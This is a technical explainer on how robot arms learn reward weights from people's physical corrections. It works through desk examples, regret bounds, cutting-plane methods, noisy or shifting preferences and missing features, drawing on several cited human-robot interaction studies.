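A robot can also limit the damage from a bad push by tracking how uncertain it is about each weight, as Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter does. Suppose the noise in people's corrections has a variance of 1, the features change one for one with the weights, and the uncertainties are unrelated. If the laptop weight has a variance of 0.01 and the height weight has a variance of 1, their gains are about 0.01 and 0.5. The sloppy push then lowers the height weight by 0.25 but raises the laptop weight by only 0.001.

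The protection works only if the robot has already learned about the laptop. If both weights start with a variance of 1, both gains are 0.5, and the sloppy push adds the same 0.05 to the laptop weight as before.

The filter worked well with simulated people whose errors were not random, but those people always moved the path towards the one they wanted. The tests therefore don't show how well it works with someone who consistently drags the arm the wrong way.

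The recorded uncertainty is still useful after people stop giving corrections. Losey and O'Malley's cautious robot considers its estimated weights and alternatives one standard deviation away. It calculates the best reward it could get under each set of weights and plans for the set where that reward is lowest. In simulation, a robot that was certain about the laptop but uncertain about a table avoided the table this way.

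StROL, by Mehta and colleagues, changes the learning rule. It builds on their condition for when a correction brings the estimate closer to the intended weights, α‖g‖² < 2(e · g), where α is the step size, g is the feature difference and e is the remaining error. The sloppy push meets this condition for any step size below about 1.15. With a step of 0.5, the estimate gets closer overall, even though the laptop weight moves the wrong way. If the slip had raised closeness by more than 0.25, which would be possible from a path further from the laptop, no step size would have met the condition.

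StROL adds a learned adjustment, ĝ, so that more pushes meet the condition:

θ̂ᵗ⁺¹ = θ̂ᵗ + α(g + ĝ)

A neural network produces ĝ. To train it, the designer supplies a distribution of likely goals and a model of the mistakes people make. The training program draws a goal, calculates the ideal push, adds noise, and adjusts the network to make this quantity as low as possible:

α²‖g + ĝ‖² − 2α e · (g + ĝ)

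This is the change in the squared error, so a negative value means the estimate has moved closer to the goal. The program can calculate e because it chose the goal. On a real robot, the network has to rely on the patterns it learned in training. For example, if the designer expects people either to want the laptop avoided or not to care about it, the network responds to an ambiguous push by moving its estimate towards one of those possibilities.

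This helps people with ordinary preferences but could make unusual ones harder to teach. Mehta and colleagues therefore keep the adjustment no larger than the original update. They warn that an unbounded adjustment could stop people from teaching goals the designer did not expect.

In simulations with a robot arm, StROL had lower regret than the additive rule and the one-feature rule, even when people's pushes were noisier than in training. With the wrong distribution of goals, its regret was not significantly different from that of the other methods.

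Twelve people then taught a real robot arm three tasks using StROL, the one-feature rule, and a method from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which learns less from pushes that none of its candidate goals explains well. Participants spent less time correcting the arm with StROL than with either other method, and its regret was lower. With the other methods, some participants pushed for a long time without success, and others gave up after a few corrections. But StROL's training included the goals of two of the three tasks, and the main results average over all three, so some of its advantage probably came from having been trained on those goals.

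### When the goal changes or people disagree

All these methods are harder to apply if the intended goal changes. Losey and colleagues note that people's objectives can change from day to day, but their model treats θ as constant. The additive rule gives equal weight to every correction, however old.

Suppose 20 corrections each lower the laptop weight by 0.05, taking it from 0 to −1. The person then buys a waterproof laptop and starts pushing the cup back towards the shorter route, raising the weight by 0.05 each time. The robot needs another 20 corrections to return the weight to zero.

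Discounting old corrections makes the robot adapt faster. If it multiplies the weight by 0.9 before adding each new correction, the weight reaches −0.44 after the first 20. Six corrections in the other direction then bring it back to zero.

But discounting also makes the robot forget preferences that still hold. In this example, the laptop weight could never go beyond −0.5, however many times the person pushed the cup away. If they then made ten corrections that concerned only height, the laptop weight would shrink from −0.44 to −0.15. The robot might start passing close to the laptop again because it had been avoiding it well enough that nobody needed to correct it.

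Losey and O'Malley's filter can do this better by assuming that the intended weights drift slightly at random between corrections, which they call "noisily constant" preferences. The robot then becomes less certain about a weight over time without changing its estimate of it. It keeps avoiding the laptop, but a new correction about the laptop has more effect.

In the one-weight example from the previous section, the gain kept falling as corrections accumulated. If the weight drifts with a variance of 0.1 between corrections, the gain instead settles at about 0.27. Each new correction then reduces the influence of all the earlier ones by 27%. But the robot never becomes very sure of the weight. After 100 corrections, the variance of its estimate is about 0.01 if it assumes a fixed goal, and about 0.27 if it allows for drift.

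Equal weighting is therefore better when the preference is stable and the corrections are noisy, while discounting old corrections or assuming drift is better when the preference changes. A sudden reversal, such as the one after buying the waterproof laptop, doesn't fit the assumption of small random drift well. Losey and O'Malley's simulated people had fixed preferences, so their experiments don't show how quickly the filter would follow a change.

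Two people who share a robot can cause similar trouble without either changing their mind. Suppose the robot has the weights (−0.25, 0, −1) and takes path B. One person pushes the cup to path C, which lowers the laptop weight to −0.4, and the robot then takes C. The other prefers the shorter route and pushes the cup back to B, which returns the laptop weight to zero. If they take turns, each will have to make the same push every time. Discounting wouldn't help, since it would only make the robot follow the latest person more closely.

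A robot that could recognise its users could keep a separate estimate for each, and both people would need to teach it only once. This fits Losey and O'Malley's description of θ as specific to the current user. Wang's learned scores transferred to people the system had not seen, but everyone in that study was trying to put shapes into holes of the matching colour, so we can learn little from it about people who want different things.

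When both people are in the room and the robot can take only one path, it needs to combine its separate estimates of their weights. Averaging the weights gives a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because doubling all of one person's weights leaves their preferences unchanged but doubles their influence on the average. Fixing everyone's length weight at −1 sets the scale, but gives more influence to people who care little about length, because their other weights become larger by comparison.

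### How the robot's behaviour affects people's corrections

The corrections people give also depend on how the robot has behaved. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into holes. Without intervention, the more competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials and the less competent one in 25%.

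The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Some participants saw short, efficient motions. Others saw legible motions, which exaggerate the robot's direction so an observer can tell early where it is going, or misleading ones that first headed towards the wrong targets.

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the less competent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and give it more time. With legible motion, people stepped in when the competent robot had an average of 16% of its path left, compared with 4% for the less competent robot. The difference was similar for efficient motion. People also made needless corrections in 9.8% of the trials where the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the less competent one. The researchers suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the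 doubt.

They also report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the less competent robot's failures, against 2.8% for the competent robot. These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's counts. The 30 people supervising the less competent robot made 1,411 corrections, and about 1,440 of their trials would have failed without one. If they had missed 11.3% of those failures and made so few needless corrections, they would have made fewer than 1,300 corrections in total. The finding about missed corrections therefore needs more caution than the finding about timing.

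In this study, the robot's legibility, or how clearly it showed its intentions, had no significant effect on how often people missed necessary corrections or made needless ones. Legibility may still be useful for other reasons.

Needless corrections are a particular concern for a robot that accumulates corrections, because they may become more common as it learns. Wang and colleagues consider them less harmful than missed corrections, since a needless correction still shows an acceptable way to do the task. That is reasonable for a robot learning where to put a block. But a robot that compares each corrected path with its own plan will rate the plan as worse, even if it was fine. Late in learning, such a correction would change the robot's estimate of the goal less under a filter that assumes a stable goal than under the additive rule. The robots in this study followed a script and never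 improved, so it is uncertain how people would respond to one that improved as they taught it.

The study also tested whether people who push harder correct the robot more precisely. Effort and precision were positively related, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the usual assumption that people trade them off against each other. But the relationship was weak, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.18 across the six conditions. Under the additive rule, a harder push bends the intended trajectory further and so changes the weights more. These results give little reason to give harder pushes that extra influence.

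## What the convergence proofs guarantee

Researchers have proved that some robots taught through corrections converge, even though people push robots imprecisely and often settle for less than the best path. Convergence can mean that the robot's behaviour becomes good on the tasks it meets, that its weights approach the intended ones, or that it will also behave well on new tasks. After two pushes, the robot at the desk had converged in its behaviour there, but its weights, (−0.25, −0.4, −1), were still well short of the intended (−0.5, −1, −1).

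Convergence of the weights is the strongest of these claims. If ξ* is the best path by the person's weights and ξ_r is the best by the robot's, the robot's regret on any task is at most

(θ* − θ̂) · [Φ(ξ*) − Φ(ξ_r)]

This holds because ξ_r scores at least as well as ξ* under the robot's own weights θ̂. At the desk, the robot's weights are off by 0.25 for height and 0.6 for the laptop, and no feature can differ by more than 1 between two paths. The person's regret therefore can't exceed 0.85 at any desk. If the errors in the weights shrink to zero, so does the regret on every task the features can describe. Good behaviour on a few tasks doesn't guarantee that the weights are accurate.

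### Good behaviour on the tasks the robot meets

In each round of coactive learning, the model of Shivaswamy and Joachims, the robot offers the best path under its current weights. The person returns a somewhat better path, and the robot applies the additive rule to it. Because all the weights start at zero, changing the step size multiplies every weight by the same number, which doesn't affect the robot's choices.

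The proof needs a measure of how helpful the returned path is. Feedback is informative if it always makes up at least a fixed fraction c of the robot's shortfall, less an allowance s_t for bad feedback in round t:

R(ξ_h; θ*) − R(ξ_r; θ*) ≥ c[R(ξ*; θ*) − R(ξ_r; θ*)] − s_t

At the desk, path A falls 0.65 short of path C. The push from A to B gains 0.15, which is 23% of the shortfall, and the push from B to C gains the remaining 0.50. Both pushes meet the condition with c = 0.23 and no allowance. If the person mistakenly pushed the cup from B back to A, the push would lose 0.15 where the condition requires a gain of at least 0.12, so that round would need an allowance of 0.27. The robot does not need c or the allowances, which appear only in the analysis.

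After T rounds, the average regret is at most

2F‖θ*‖ / (c√T) + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / (cT)

Here ‖θ*‖ is the length of the intended weight vector, and F is the maximum length of a path's feature vector. With consistently informative feedback, the second term disappears and the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it. But if every round needs an allowance of 0.05 and c is 0.23, the second term stays at about 0.22 no matter how long the robot learns.

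The proof compares two ways of measuring the robot's weights. Write D for the feature difference in a round, Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r).

1. The squared length of the weight vector changes in each round by 2θ̂ · D + ‖D‖². The first part is never positive, because the robot had offered the path that scored highest under θ̂. The second is at most 4F². After T rounds, the weight vector is therefore no longer than 2F√T.
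2. The weights are the sum of all the feature differences, so θ* · θ̂ is the total improvement that people's corrections made, measured by the intended reward.
3. The product θ* · θ̂ can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2F√T‖θ*‖.
4. Each correction made up at least a fraction c of that round's regret, apart from the allowance. Dividing by c and T gives the bound.

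If the robot kept making equally bad choices, the total improvement from people's corrections would grow in proportion to T, but the length of the weight vector keeps that total from growing faster than √T. This does not prove that θ̂ gets close to θ*.

The guarantee covers any sequence of tasks, even one chosen to make the robot fail, but it can be very loose. For the three paths on the desk, F is 1.22 and ‖θ*‖ is 1.5. With c = 0.23, the bound drops below 0.65, the regret of the worst path, only after about 600 rounds, whereas the robot in the example needed two pushes. The bound also limits only the average regret, so a robot that has done well for a long time can still do badly on a particular task.

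No learning method can improve on the square-root rate in every case. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a sequence in which each task depends on a feature that none of the others share. The person always returns the best answer, but the system learns nothing from it about the next task, so it can be wrong in every round. A robot benefits from old corrections only to the extent that the same features come up again.

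In their simulations, regret was higher with c = 0.1 than with c = 1, but much less than ten times as high. They also tested feedback based on real relevance ratings for web pages, which no weighted sum of the available features could reproduce exactly. Regret then levelled off above zero, which is consistent with the allowance term in the bound.

### Robot arms that learn from slightly better paths

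Jain and colleagues adapted the proof to robot arms and required only that corrections be informative on average. They tested the method on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery-checkout tasks. To judge the results, they had experts rate 3,400 paths from 1 to 5, then compared the rating of the robot's top choice with the best rating available. The learning algorithm never received these ratings as numbers.

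The figures below are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, for robots that started untrained. A score of 100% means always choosing a path with the highest available rating. Even the worst path can score 20%, because the lowest rating is 1.

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning | 89% | 85% |
| Preferences coded by hand | 57% | 44% |
| Treating each correction as the best path | 45% | 54% |
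| Avoiding collisions only | 40% | 38% |

The third method received the same kind of feedback as coactive learning but treated every correction as an ideal demonstration. It accumulated examples that contradicted each other, and it did worse than the hand-coded preferences in the grocery tasks.

Seven people then trained real robots, five on the grocery tasks and two on the household ones. They gave about five corrections per task, typically choosing a better path from a ranked list three times and adjusting a point on the path twice. Training took an average of 5.5 minutes per grocery task. The study shows that the method is practical, but it was too small to show much about how preferences differ between people.

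Jain and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which doesn't establish their further claim that the learned score converges in theory to the user's hidden one. As Jin and colleagues point out, such a bound concerns the value of the robot's behaviour, and the objective itself may not have converged.

### Narrowing down the weights

Jin and colleagues' method tracks every set of weights consistent with the corrections so far. It uses only the direction of each push. In the simplest case, it works like a guessing game in which the answer is always "higher" or "lower".

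Suppose the only unknown weight is w, a penalty on the cup's height, and the robot's best height for the cup is 30 − w centimetres. The person wants the cup at 20 centimetres, so the intended penalty is 10. The robot is given only the range 0 to 16 for this penalty.

| Range for w | Robot's guess | Height | Person's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 8 | 22 cm | Down |
| 8 to 16 | 12 | 18 cm | Up |
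| 8 to 12 | 10 | 20 cm | None |

The first push rules out every penalty below 8, whether the person lowers the cup by 1 centimetre or by 10.

With several weights, the possible values form a region in a space with one dimension per weight. Each correction gives a linear inequality that the intended weights must satisfy, and so rules out a half-space. The boundary of this half-space consists of the weights under which the correction neither raises nor lowers the path's cost. It always passes through the robot's current guess, because the robot planned a path that was locally best under that guess, so a small change in any direction makes no difference to the cost the guess assigns.

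The robot can't control which way the person pushes, so the cut could run at any angle. If the guess were near the edge of the region, a correction might remove only a sliver. Jin and colleagues therefore place the guess near the middle, at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. The region's centre of gravity would give a better guarantee in high dimensions, since each cut through it leaves at most about 63% of the volume, but it takes much longer to compute.

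For N unknown weights, the theorem states that each correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/N of the region's volume. If no weight can be larger than W in size, the volume falls to (2ε)ᴺ or less within

K = N log(W/ε) / −log(1 − 1/N)

corrections, where ε is a tolerance chosen by the designer. With W = 5 and ε = 0.1, K is 29 for three weights, 55 for four and 372 for ten. It grows roughly with the square of the number of weights.

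For two weights, the stated fraction slightly overstates how much each correction removes. It implies that every correction removes at least half the region, but if the region is a triangle, a cut through the centre parallel to one side can leave five-ninths of it. The region still shrinks exponentially, although the exact value of K is wrong. The ellipsoid fills at least a minimum share of the region, and every cut through the centre removes half the ellipsoid, so each correction shrinks the region by at least some fixed factor.

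A small volume also doesn't guarantee that the guess is close to the intended weights, although Jin and colleagues suggest reading ε as an indicator of that distance. With two weights and ε = 0.1, a region 4 units long and 0.01 wide meets the stopping condition, but two sets of weights inside it can be almost 4 units apart.

The theorem also assumes that the intended weights lie in the starting region and that each correction, or the average of several, points in an improving direction. If several motions are locally best, the person must aim every correction at the same one. The count of K assumes that the person keeps correcting until the region is small enough.

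### Tests with people and a quadrotor

Seventeen volunteers taught simulated robots by pressing keys. In one game, an arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a quadrotor drone had to fly through a gate and land. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Their features were general, such as each coordinate and its square.

Each person played five rounds of each game with the directional method and five with the additive rule, without knowing which was in use. The additive rule used the duration of a key press as the size of the correction. A round failed if the robot had not succeeded after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

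| Game and method | Successful rounds | Corrections per success |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, directional | 97.7% | 3.66 |
| Arm, additive | 80.0% | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor, directional | 94% | 3.27 |
| Quadrotor, additive | 82% | 12.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. But the additive rule might do better when people push an arm by hand, because holding a key for the right length of time is an awkward way to tell a robot how far to move.

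One person, who had practised on the simulated game, then taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate. On the first flight it passed to the right of the gate, and on the second it flew too low. On the third it made an emergency stop just before hitting the left pillar, but the person had already pressed a key to steer it away, so the correction still counted. It succeeded on the fourth flight, after three corrections. This was a single run, but it shows the method can work outside a simulation.

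The theorem can't explain these successes because they came far too early. The quadrotor game had seven unknown weights, each at most 8 in size, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives an upper limit of 199 corrections. People needed about three because a round ended when the quadrotor got through the gate, whatever its weights were. In one round that Jin and colleagues describe in detail, three of the seven weights were still at their starting values when the quadrotor succeeded, and another had jumped from −2.45 to 4.89 after the last correction.

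### Learning a safety limit

A later paper by the same group, *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), applies the idea to limits a robot must not cross. It keeps the robot's task cost fixed and learns a weighted sum of features that must stay below zero. The robot replans continually, so it can respond to each correction as it moves.

A correction now gives two inequalities. The first again comes from the direction of the push, which should lower the task cost or make the robot safer, with safety counting for more as the robot nears the limit. The second comes from the assumption that people step in before something goes wrong, which implies that the robot's plan was still on the safe side of the limit when they corrected it.

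Their theorem also handles the stopping problem more carefully. They assume that a whole set of weights would satisfy the person, and that this set contains a ball of some minimum size. As long as the robot's guess is outside the set, no valid correction can remove any of the ball, so the region of remaining candidate weights can't become smaller than the ball. Each correction shrinks that region, so the guess must enter the acceptable set within a limited number of corrections.

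If the right weights lie outside the starting region, the guess moves towards the region's edge, and the robot can report this as a warning. In one simulation, an intended weight was 1 but the allowed range ended at 0.8, and the method stopped after seven corrections. The proof covers ranges that are too narrow, but it assumes that suitable weights exist for the robot's features.

Fifteen people tried the method. In two simulated games, flying a drone through a gate and moving a gripper through a slot, 89.3% of trials succeeded, and successful trials took about 16 corrections. The same people then taught a real robot arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past. The arm succeeded in 84% of trials, after an average of about seven corrections. Xie and colleagues say wrong corrections were the main reason for failure. In one drone trial, the person pressed "up" by mistake at the start and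 could not fix the motion afterwards.

### Why good behaviour can hide wrong weights

The desk example shows that a robot may succeed after learning only upper bounds on the height and laptop weights. The push from A to B means that lowering the cup by 0.5 is worth an extra 0.1 in length, so the height weight must be below −0.2. The push from B to C means that reducing closeness by 0.8 is worth an extra 0.3 in length, so the laptop weight must be below −0.375.

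No number of further corrections at this desk can identify the intended weights. Three paths allow only three comparisons, and the remaining one, between A and C, follows from the other two. Someone with the weights (−3, −0.4, −1) would rank the paths in the same order as the person at the desk, despite caring far more about height and far less about the laptop.

A second desk can provide more information. Suppose everything is the same except that path C has to go around a lamp, which increases its length from 0.6 to 0.9.

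| Weights (height, laptop, length) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned at the first desk: (−0.25, −0.4, −1) | −0.76 | −0.735 | −1.015 | B |
| Intended: (−0.5, −1, −1) | −1.5 | −1.35 | −1.15 | C |
| After one more push: (−0.25, −0.8, −1) | −1.12 | −1.095 | −1.055 | C |

The robot takes path B, which gives the person a regret of 0.2, and they push the cup to C. This correction means that reducing closeness by 0.8 is worth an extra 0.6 in length, so the laptop weight must be below −0.75. With a step size of 0.5, the additive rule moves that weight from −0.4 to −0.8, and the robot now takes C. The largest regret the person could have at any other desk has fallen from 0.85 to 0.45. The height weight is still −0.25, because both desks offer the same choice between A and B.

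All these inequalities limit the weights from one side only. A laptop weight of −5 would fit every correction so far, though it would send the cup on absurdly long detours. To rule it out, a person has to correct the robot for taking too long a detour. Suppose a third desk has a short path beside the laptop and a detour that reduces closeness by 0.8 but adds 0.9 to the length. A robot with a laptop weight of −2 would take the detour. The person would push it back to the short path, which shows that the weight is above −1.125. A robot with a weight of −0.8 would take the short path without being corrected, so it would learn nothing.

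Guessing from the middle of the region helps because the robot makes mistakes in both directions and learns from both. If its weights instead rise gradually from zero, the person mostly corrects it for not being careful enough. The drawback of starting in the middle is that the person has to put up with some excessive detours.

Real arms can follow infinitely many paths, so one task can in principle reveal much more about the weights than three paths do. Jin and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with four weights. Their method found the true weights whatever the size of the corrections. At two of the three sizes they tried, the additive rule settled on different weights, though its regret and the error in its path had fallen to zero. They suggest that these weights produced the same motion as the true ones. At the largest size, the regret and error later rose sharply because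 the corrections overshot.

But the simulated teacher kept correcting errors however small, and people don't do that. In the one-weight example, if regret is half the square of the error in height, an error of 2 centimetres gives a regret of 2, and an error of 1 centimetre gives a regret of 0.5. The benefit of correcting the robot therefore shrinks faster than the error does. In the pendulum test, the directional method found the right path after about 10 corrections but needed about 20 to find the right weights, so a human teacher would probably have stopped before the weights were right.

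People may stop correcting a robot while they can still see room for improvement. Jain and colleagues told participants to continue until they were satisfied with the robot's top path, but the five people who trained the grocery robot rated their own results 3.8 out of 5 on average.

In the drone study, the robot learned where the gate's top edge was but almost nothing about the bottom edge. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone was always climbing and people mostly corrected it near the top edge. Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if a target is below the gate, and recommend training on more varied targets. More corrections on the same targets would not help, since the drone was already getting through the gate.

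### What carries over to new tasks

A robot with imperfect weights can still do well on new tasks if they resemble the old ones. Suppose each task is drawn at random from a fixed mix. At the start of each round, the robot's weights depend only on earlier tasks, so its expected regret in that round equals its expected regret with those weights on a new task from the mix. A bound on average regret therefore also applies to new tasks if the robot uses its weights from a randomly chosen round. The argument fails if the mix changes, as it would for the drone with a low target.

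Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, prove a guarantee for a robot that learns by asking people which of two paths they prefer. The robot keeps every reward function consistent with all the answers so far and asks only about pairs that the remaining functions rank differently. Each answer therefore rules out at least one function, and the robot can keep learning after its behaviour looks right. If every answer is correct, then with high probability the learned reward will rank only a small share of new pairs from the same source differently from the person.

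Predicting people's choices between typical pairs of paths is easier than finding the best path. A planner searches for the highest-scoring path, which may be one of the few that the reward function scores incorrectly.

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, robot arms trained on other tasks started out better than untrained ones when the object, the surroundings, or both were new, though tasks where both were new were the hardest. With more feedback, the untrained robots caught up. Another system, which had learned from the experts' ratings, did better on new tasks at first, but the coactive robot overtook it after about five corrections. Earlier training thus meant that people had to make fewer corrections on a new task, but they still had to make some.

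### The assumptions behind the proofs

All these proofs assume that the robot already has features, or a family of reward functions, that can express what the person wants. In the web-page experiment, where this was only roughly true, learning still helped, but some regret remained. In Jin and colleagues' games, general features were enough for avoiding one obstacle or passing through one gate, but that is much easier than expressing a person's preferences across many tasks.

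The proofs also assume that corrections improve the robot's behaviour, at least on average. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked a similar assumption using the clicks of 16 students searching the web. The ranking inferred from the clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10%, and equally good for the rest, usually because the clicks hadn't changed the order. However, someone moving a robot arm may make different mistakes from someone clicking on links.

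The effect of a mistaken correction depends on the method. Suppose the person at the desk accidentally lifts the cup from path B to path A. The additive rule raises the height weight by 0.25, and one push back down cancels the change. A method that rules out weights would keep only height weights above −0.2 and permanently discard the true value of −0.5. Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that a single false answer has the same effect on the basic form of their method. To prevent this, they collect answers in batches and assume that up to a certain share of each batch may be wrong. The method then keeps a reward function that disagrees with a few answers, but the region of possible weights shrinks more slowly. It did much better than existing methods when a high percentage of answers were wrong. Those tests used comparisons between pairs, and nobody has shown that the remedy works as well for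 physical pushes.

Finally, the inequalities used in the proofs hold only if the robot plans well enough. The bound on regret depends on the robot offering the best path under its current weights. If its planner keeps missing good paths by a wide margin, the first step of the proof fails and regret may never shrink to zero. The cutting method needs only a path that no small change would improve, which is easier to find. Jain and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the robot offered five random paths instead of its best ones, and the person picked the best of the five. The robot still improved, but it needed more feedback to reach the same quality.

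## Features that the robot lacks or confuses with others

Suppose a vase stands beside the laptop on the desk. The person doesn't mind coffee near the laptop but is fond of the vase, so they push the cup away from the vase. The robot has features for height, closeness to the laptop and length, but none for the vase. The push lowers closeness to the laptop from 0.9 to 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the additive rule lowers the laptop weight from 0 to −0.4. The robot then steers around the laptop, which also takes the cup around the vase, so the person is satisfied.

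At a second desk with a longer detour, the vase is again beside the laptop, and another push takes the laptop weight to −0.8.

Somebody then moves the vase at the first desk onto the detour. The robot carries the cup close past the vase to avoid a laptop that nobody is worried about. The person pushes the cup back to the short path, which raises the laptop weight to −0.4. The robot still takes the detour, because it gains 0.32 from the reduced closeness to the laptop and loses only 0.3 from the extra length, so the person has to push again. One push would have been enough if they had corrected the robot only once before the vase moved.

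No weight on avoiding the laptop works for every position of the vase. If the weight sends the cup around the laptop, the robot fails when the vase is on the detour, and if it doesn't, the robot fails when the vase is beside the laptop. The intended goal is not among the robot's candidate goals, so corrections will keep raising and lowering the weight for as long as people keep moving the vase.

A robot that keeps a probability for each candidate goal has the same problem. Suppose it considers only two people, one with a weight of −1 on the laptop and one who doesn't care about it, and treats each push at the first desk as a Boltzmann choice between the planned path and the corrected one. The first person would choose the corrected path with probability 0.62, and the second with probability 0.43. Ten such pushes make the odds about 45 to 1 in favour of avoiding the laptop. Bayes' rule only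 compares the candidates with each other, so the robot can become very confident in a goal that fits the pushes poorly if the other candidates fit them worse.

Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017), in *Coactive Critiquing*, extended the regret bound for coactive learning to cover missing features. Write m_t for the part of the improvement in round t that comes from features the robot lacks. The average regret after T rounds is then at most

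2F‖θ*‖ / (c√T) + (s₁ + m₁ + … + s_T + m_T) / (cT)

The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier bound. At the first desk, the push gains 0.8 by protecting the vase and loses 0.3 in length. The known features account for −0.3 of the total gain of 0.5, so m is 0.8. If every round is like this, with c = 1 and no mistakes, the second term stays at 0.8 however many corrections the person makes. The bound is then useless, because the person would lose only 0.5 if the robot never learned anything.

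Teso and colleagues also tested a remedy on simulated users whose preferences involved 50 features. Their system started with two features. Whenever no set of weights could account for all the corrections so far, it had the user explain why the corrected option was better and added the answer as a new feature. It typically reached zero regret after 41 rounds, with about 30 features. A learner that had a random 80% of the features from the start never reached zero regret. The simulated users could always name a feature that mattered, but real people may find this harder.

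At the desk, this test would detect the problem only after the vase moved, because until then a strong enough negative weight on the laptop fits every correction. A slip of the hand can also contradict earlier corrections, so the robot might ask a clumsy person many unnecessary questions.

### Learning less from a push that the features don't explain

The way a person pushes can give an earlier warning that the robot lacks a feature. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who pushes a robot away from their body and also moves the arm slightly closer to the table. If the robot has a feature for the table but none for the person, it learns from the additive rule to stay low. But someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it straight down.

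Their method therefore measures how much of the push was wasted, judged by the features the robot has. The robot first works out how the push u_h changed those features. It then searches for u*, the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a longer paper from the same group, the robot's confidence that it understands the push is

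β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is how many numbers describe a push, λ is the weight on effort, and β is the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann model. Designers usually fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it anew from each push.

Suppose a push has only a sideways part and a downward part, the robot's only feature is height, and λ is 1. If someone pushes with a force of 10 sideways and 2 down, a push of 2 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ is 2 / [2 × (104 − 4)] = 0.01. If the force is 10 down and 2 sideways, β̂ is 2 / [2 × (104 − 100)] = 0.25, which is 25 times as high.

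To interpret β̂, its confidence estimate, the robot needs to know what values to expect. To find these values, researchers asked 12 people to push a real arm while it followed a fixed path. Each person was trying to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or the angle of the cup. The researchers calculated β̂ from the recordings with and without the intended feature in the robot's set, and it was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. The robot can use the two sets of values to convert any new β̂ into a probability that its features can explain the push.

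The robot uses this in a modified version of the additive rule, where ΔΦ is the feature difference between the corrected and planned paths:

θ̂ᵗ⁺¹ = θ̂ᵗ + αpΔΦ, with p = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

Γ₁ = P(explained | β̂) × exp(θ̂ᵗ⁺¹ · ΔΦ)

Γ₀ = P(unexplained | β̂) × C exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

Γ₁ is large when the features probably explain the push and the new weights favour the change. Γ₀ models the change as random noise around the planned path. The designer sets ν, which controls how widely the noise spreads, and the constant C makes the noise term a probability distribution. The new weights appear on both sides of the rule, so the robot has to solve it numerically.

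When p is 1, the update is the ordinary additive rule, and when p is 0, the robot learns nothing. With p = 0.1, a push that would have lowered a weight by 0.4 lowers it by only 0.04. Setting ν far too low or far too high moves p toward 1 and removes the protection, so the designer has to tune ν using recorded pushes.

Another 12 people then corrected the arm during two kinds of task. In one, it carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot lacked the relevant feature in half the tasks. Everyone used both the additive rule and the confidence-weighted rule without being told how either worked. The table compares the confidence-weighted rule with the additive rule.

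| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights moved | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Shorter (p = 0.0025) |

The additive rule's weights moved further because people repeatedly had to undo changes they had not wanted. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence-weighted rule. That rule's extra caution did no measurable harm when the robot had the right feature, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small effect.

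The survey found no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task as people wanted or understood how they wanted it done, which is the main limitation. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle can avoid drawing a false conclusion about the table, but it still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright, so the person will have to make the same correction next time.

Confidence can also be low when the robot has the right feature. In a separate test, people guided the arm through whole demonstrations of keeping a cup close to the table. The robot's feature was the sum of the cup's heights along the path, which is lowest if the cup drops to the table immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations fitted the feature poorly, but twelve together identified the right weight. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature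 from a wrong observation model.

### Showing the robot what it lacks

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot stops when its confidence, β̂, falls below a threshold and asks the person to teach it a new feature. The person does this with feature traces, short movements that begin where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to the vase, they would hold the gripper over the vase and guide it outwards until they were comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

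The person doesn't have to put a number on anything. The robot assumes only that the feature keeps falling along each trace, apart from some noise. It trains a neural network φ to predict which of two states has more of the feature:

P(s has more than s′) = exp[φ(s)] / (exp[φ(s)] + exp[φ(s′)])

Every pair of states on a trace gives one training example, so a trace of 31 states gives 465. Ten traces provide thousands of these comparisons from a few minutes of movement. Training also pushes all the starting points towards one shared value and all the end points towards another.

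The new feature starts with a weight of zero. The robot then reapplies the additive rule to the push it couldn't explain, changing only the weight on the feature whose value changed most, which is now the new one. If the push lowered closeness to the vase from 0.9 to 0.1, the vase weight becomes −0.4 and the laptop weight stays the same. But the robot revisits only the push that triggered the lesson. If it had wrongly attributed earlier pushes to the laptop, those errors would remain in the running estimate.

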